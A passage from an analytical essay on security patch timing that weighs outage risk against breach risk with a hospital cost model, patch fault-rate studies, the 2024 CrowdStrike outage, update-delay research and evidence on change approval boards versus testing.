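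The best wait also depends on what an outage costs. If losing the pathology server for a day cost the hospital $1 million, the best wait at the higher attack risk would again be about seven days. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams develop this idea in a later economic model, where large organizations trade confidentiality against availability. A hospital that can't treat patients without its systems would put more weight on availability than a company that mainly fears stolen data.

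### How often patches are faulty

Measured fault rates for patches vary widely because researchers count different things. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. According to Beale's *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), they estimated that about 7% of the fixes were incomplete and 5% introduced a new problem. Beale also cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which 15–24% of sampled fixes for bugs in large operating systems were incorrect.

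Only some of these faults justify waiting. An incomplete patch still closes part of a flaw that would stay fully open if a hospital refused the patch. The greater concern is a patch that introduces a new problem. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Programmers added a check to stop network devices with illegal names from crashing the system, but the check also rejected most valid names.

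A new problem in a patch may never affect a particular hospital, so the chance of an outage is lower than the share of faulty patches. The nearest measurement comes from a UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which reviewed over a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 1.6% of all the changes and 3.8% of the major ones caused an incident. These were changes of all kinds, many of them probably riskier than a security patch.

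Waiting helps only if faults come to light quickly. Beale used AI models to analyze the history of the Linux kernel and counted how often a fix needed another fix:

| Time since the original fix | Follow-up fixes per 100 fixes (2018–2023) |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 |
| 1 year | 6.4 |
| 2 years | 7.6 |

Less than a third of the problems found within two years had appeared in the first month. If faults appeared that slowly in the hospital example, waiting would hardly help. With a decay time of 60 days instead of seven, the first day's wait would save $67 and add $200 in breach risk, so the hospital should patch at once even at the lower attack risk. Many of these problems are minor, however, and a fault that crashes a server is likely to be noticed sooner.

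Early follow-ups became rarer in 2026. Linux fixes from May to July had 1.0 to 1.4 follow-ups per 100 within 30 days, compared with 2.1 to 2.4 for fixes from three sampled months in 2025. Fixes may have improved, perhaps with the help of AI. Or developers may have been too busy with old code to check the new fixes, since the number of fixes had at least doubled while the number of quick follow-ups stayed about the same. Among fixes to code more than six months old, the share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%. Beale expects data from 2027 to show which explanation is right. If developers are only finding the faults later, a month without complaints is weaker evidence that a patch is safe than it used to be.

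Patches written by AI may need more testing. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of AI-written patches for such flaws fixed the problem without causing a new security problem or making a mistaken change to the application. The models had received a mixture of correct and incorrect information, and the patches were their raw output. A maintainer would normally review a patch before releasing it, but maintainers are already overloaded with reviews.

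### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage CrowdStrike caused on 19 July 2024 is the best-known argument for caution. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, so a fault in it can stop the whole computer. That morning, the company sent out a file of new detection settings that crashed about 8.5 million machines. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but IT staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

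CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in its checking software had let the faulty file through. The company released new versions of its program in stages but sent files like this one to every customer at once. Customers could delay a new version of the program but not these files. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

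The outage is much stronger evidence for staged rollouts than for approval boards, because no customer's board saw the file. It also shows that even a two-hour wait can be useful, since a customer who could have held the file back that long would have avoided the crash.

The hospital example leads to a similar conclusion when faults appear within hours. If the fault risk decays over 2.4 hours instead of seven days, the best wait at the higher attack risk is about seven hours. Waiting that long reduces the expected loss to $800, from $4,000 for patching at once. So even when the attack risk is high, it can be worth testing a patch on a few machines in the morning and installing it on the rest in the evening.

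Updates can also be malicious. In Alger (2026), *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig points to SolarWinds and XZ Utils, two products whose updates attackers had secretly altered. A short wait would rarely have helped, because the altered updates went undiscovered for about nine months at SolarWinds and about five weeks at XZ Utils.

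### Updating at once or a month later

In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) estimated how much protection organizations lose by delaying updates. They studied advanced persistent threats, which are highly skilled groups that attack chosen targets over long periods. From more than 500 reports, they collected about 350 campaigns by 86 such groups between 2008 and 2020. For each month, they worked out which versions of five common desktop programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader, an organization would have been running under different update policies. They counted a campaign as successful if it could exploit one of those versions.

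Most reports gave only the month of an attack, so the researchers calculated each result twice, first assuming that an update arrived before any attack in the same month, then assuming that it arrived after.

| Update policy | Updates installed over 12 years | Campaigns that succeed, update first | Campaigns that succeed, attack first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every update at once | 360 | 22% | 58% |
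| Install every update after a month | 357 | 58% | 64% |
| Install after a month, but only once a flaw is public | 44 | 61% | 67% |
| Install every update after three months | 350 | 72% | 75% |
| Install every update after seven months | 337 | 86% | 88% |

If updates come first, waiting a month raises the probability of compromise 2.6-fold, from 22% to 58%. The odds, which are the ratio of successful campaigns to failed ones, rise 4.9-fold. If attacks come first, updating at once barely helps, lowering the share of campaigns that succeed from 64% to 58%. The true benefit of updating at once lies between these two estimates.

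Faster attackers could raise or lower the benefit of updating at once. If AI brings an attack forward from six weeks after the patch's release to one week, updating at once prevents a break-in that a monthly schedule would now allow. If AI brings the attack forward to before the release, updating quickly no longer helps against the first attack.

The third policy, which skips updates that don't fix a publicly known flaw, requires only 12% as many updates as installing everything after a month, with almost the same risk of compromise. Installing fewer updates gives an organization fewer chances to break something and more time to test each one. However, this result comes from a period when fairly few updates fixed public flaws. If AI-driven discovery means that nearly every update fixes one, the policy will leave few updates to skip.

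The study assumes that an organization is a target and that each campaign remains active until 2020, so its percentages don't measure a typical company's risk. It also covers desktop programs, which are easier to update than a hospital's servers.

Alger reports a survey of more than 900 security practitioners that also supports fast patching. Known flaws had led to breaches at 77% of organizations that patched within 24 hours and 97% of those that took four to seven days. But organizations that patch within a day probably have better security in other ways, and only 9% of respondents patched serious flaws that fast.

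### Does outside approval catch bad changes?

Google's DORA research program surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents whose significant changes needed approval from a change advisory board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Adding approvals was associated with larger and less frequent releases, which DORA links to more failures.

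The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which draws on earlier DORA surveys, calls approval by an outside body "worse than having no change approval process at all". Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the passage.

Surveys like these can show that slow approval and poor performance often occur together, but not that one causes the other. A company with fragile old systems may create a board because its changes keep failing, which would make the board look worse than it is. DORA also counts slow delivery as part of low performance, so organizations with a slow approval process will tend to score lower even if the process does some good. The finding on failed changes is more informative, since preventing failures is a board's main purpose, but respondents were still reporting on their own organizations, and the surveys could miss a small benefit.

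DORA's alternative is also hard to apply to a supplier's patch. *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a teammate review each change, with automated tests to catch mistakes. Peer review suits a company writing its own software, but a hospital usually can't read its supplier's code. It can still use automated tests and follow DORA's advice not to put every change through the same process.

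The FCA's review is useful because it covers records of real changes as well as opinions. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that some boards had never rejected one. The FCA suggests that boards may do more to keep changes from conflicting with each other than to inspect them.

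Engineers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the board is useless. But emergency changes, which usually get a quicker review, caused incidents slightly less often than changes overall (1.5% compared with 1.6%). The FCA isn't sure why, but suggests that staff may be more alert in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when the change is made.

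Some control over changes is still worth keeping. A smaller share of changes caused incidents at firms whose change management rules had been in place for more than a year, and at firms that released changes often and used more automation. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on the firm's own survey, found that good change management went with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not. DORA found that people who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top-performing group.

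### Testing and approval are different purchases

Testing produces new information by running the patch on a copy of the system, while an approval board mostly weighs information already gathered. The next table adds both to the hospital example, assuming that a day of testing catches three-quarters of faults and a board catches a quarter. These rates are also invented.

| What the hospital does | Expected loss at 0.01% attack risk a day | Expected loss at 0.1% attack risk a day |
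|---|---|---|
| Installs at once | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Tests for a day | $1,070 | $2,870 |
| Asks a board that answers in a day | $2,800 | $4,600 |
| Asks a board that answers in two weeks | $3,210 | $28,410 |
| Waits two weeks without asking anyone | $3,340 | $28,540 |

A day of testing is the best choice at both levels of attack risk, while the approval board that decides in a day is useful only at the lower level. Testing would be better still if AI-generated tests could catch as many faults in two hours.

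The last two rows show how a board can get credit for savings that come mostly from delay. At the lower attack risk, the hospital loses about $790 less by asking the slow board than by installing at once. About $660 of that comes from waiting while other customers discover the faults, and only about $130 comes from the board's judgment. A hospital that looked at its records would see fewer outages and might conclude that the meetings prevented them. It could get most of the benefit without meetings, from a rule to wait a week before patching low-risk systems.

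The table leaves out the work of scheduling patches safely. A board that stops two teams from restarting connected servers on the same night prevents outages even if it never evaluates a patch. But scheduling needs a shared calendar and someone to resolve conflicts, so it shouldn't take two weeks.

### Speed first, except where an outage is dangerous

By the summer of 2026, some practitioners thought the balance had shifted toward faster patching. Ivan Milenkovic, a vice president at Qualys, said that "for the very first time" he thought the risk of not patching was greater than the risk of a patch stopping a live service. The Stack's *Security teams are feeling the pressure of AI-powered bug disclosure* also quotes Andy Smith, head of security architecture at the software company Sage, who said security teams had to work faster or be "drowned out" by attacks, even simple ones. In Alger's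 article, Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck goes further and calls periodic maintenance outages antiquated.

Qualys sells patching software, so Milenkovic has an interest in this view. In the hospital example, the view implies that the daily attack risk has passed 0.03% for most systems. That is plausible for servers on the public internet after cases like PaperCut, but much less so for a machine that outsiders can't reach.

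Updates also become riskier to install as they contain more patches. The Stack reports that Microsoft released a record 620 patches in its July 2026 update and another 421 in August. If a hospital's monthly update contains 100 fixes and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking something, the whole update has nearly a 10% chance of doing so. Faster discovery of vulnerabilities can therefore make testing more valuable while also making delay more dangerous.

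Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace says organizations that rely on industrial equipment or old systems often delay patches because an untested update can stop production, not because they are negligent. They have to decide how much exposure to accept while they check a fix. Fier speaks as a supplier, but the Australian health agency's phone calls to the ambulance service before patching suggest that hospitals see the problem similarly.

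Approval through such a call remains worthwhile when attackers are fast, because staff learn whether anyone needs the system right now, which no test could show them. At the higher attack risk in the hospital example, an hour's delay adds about $83 to the expected loss from a breach, compared with $28,000 for a two-week delay.
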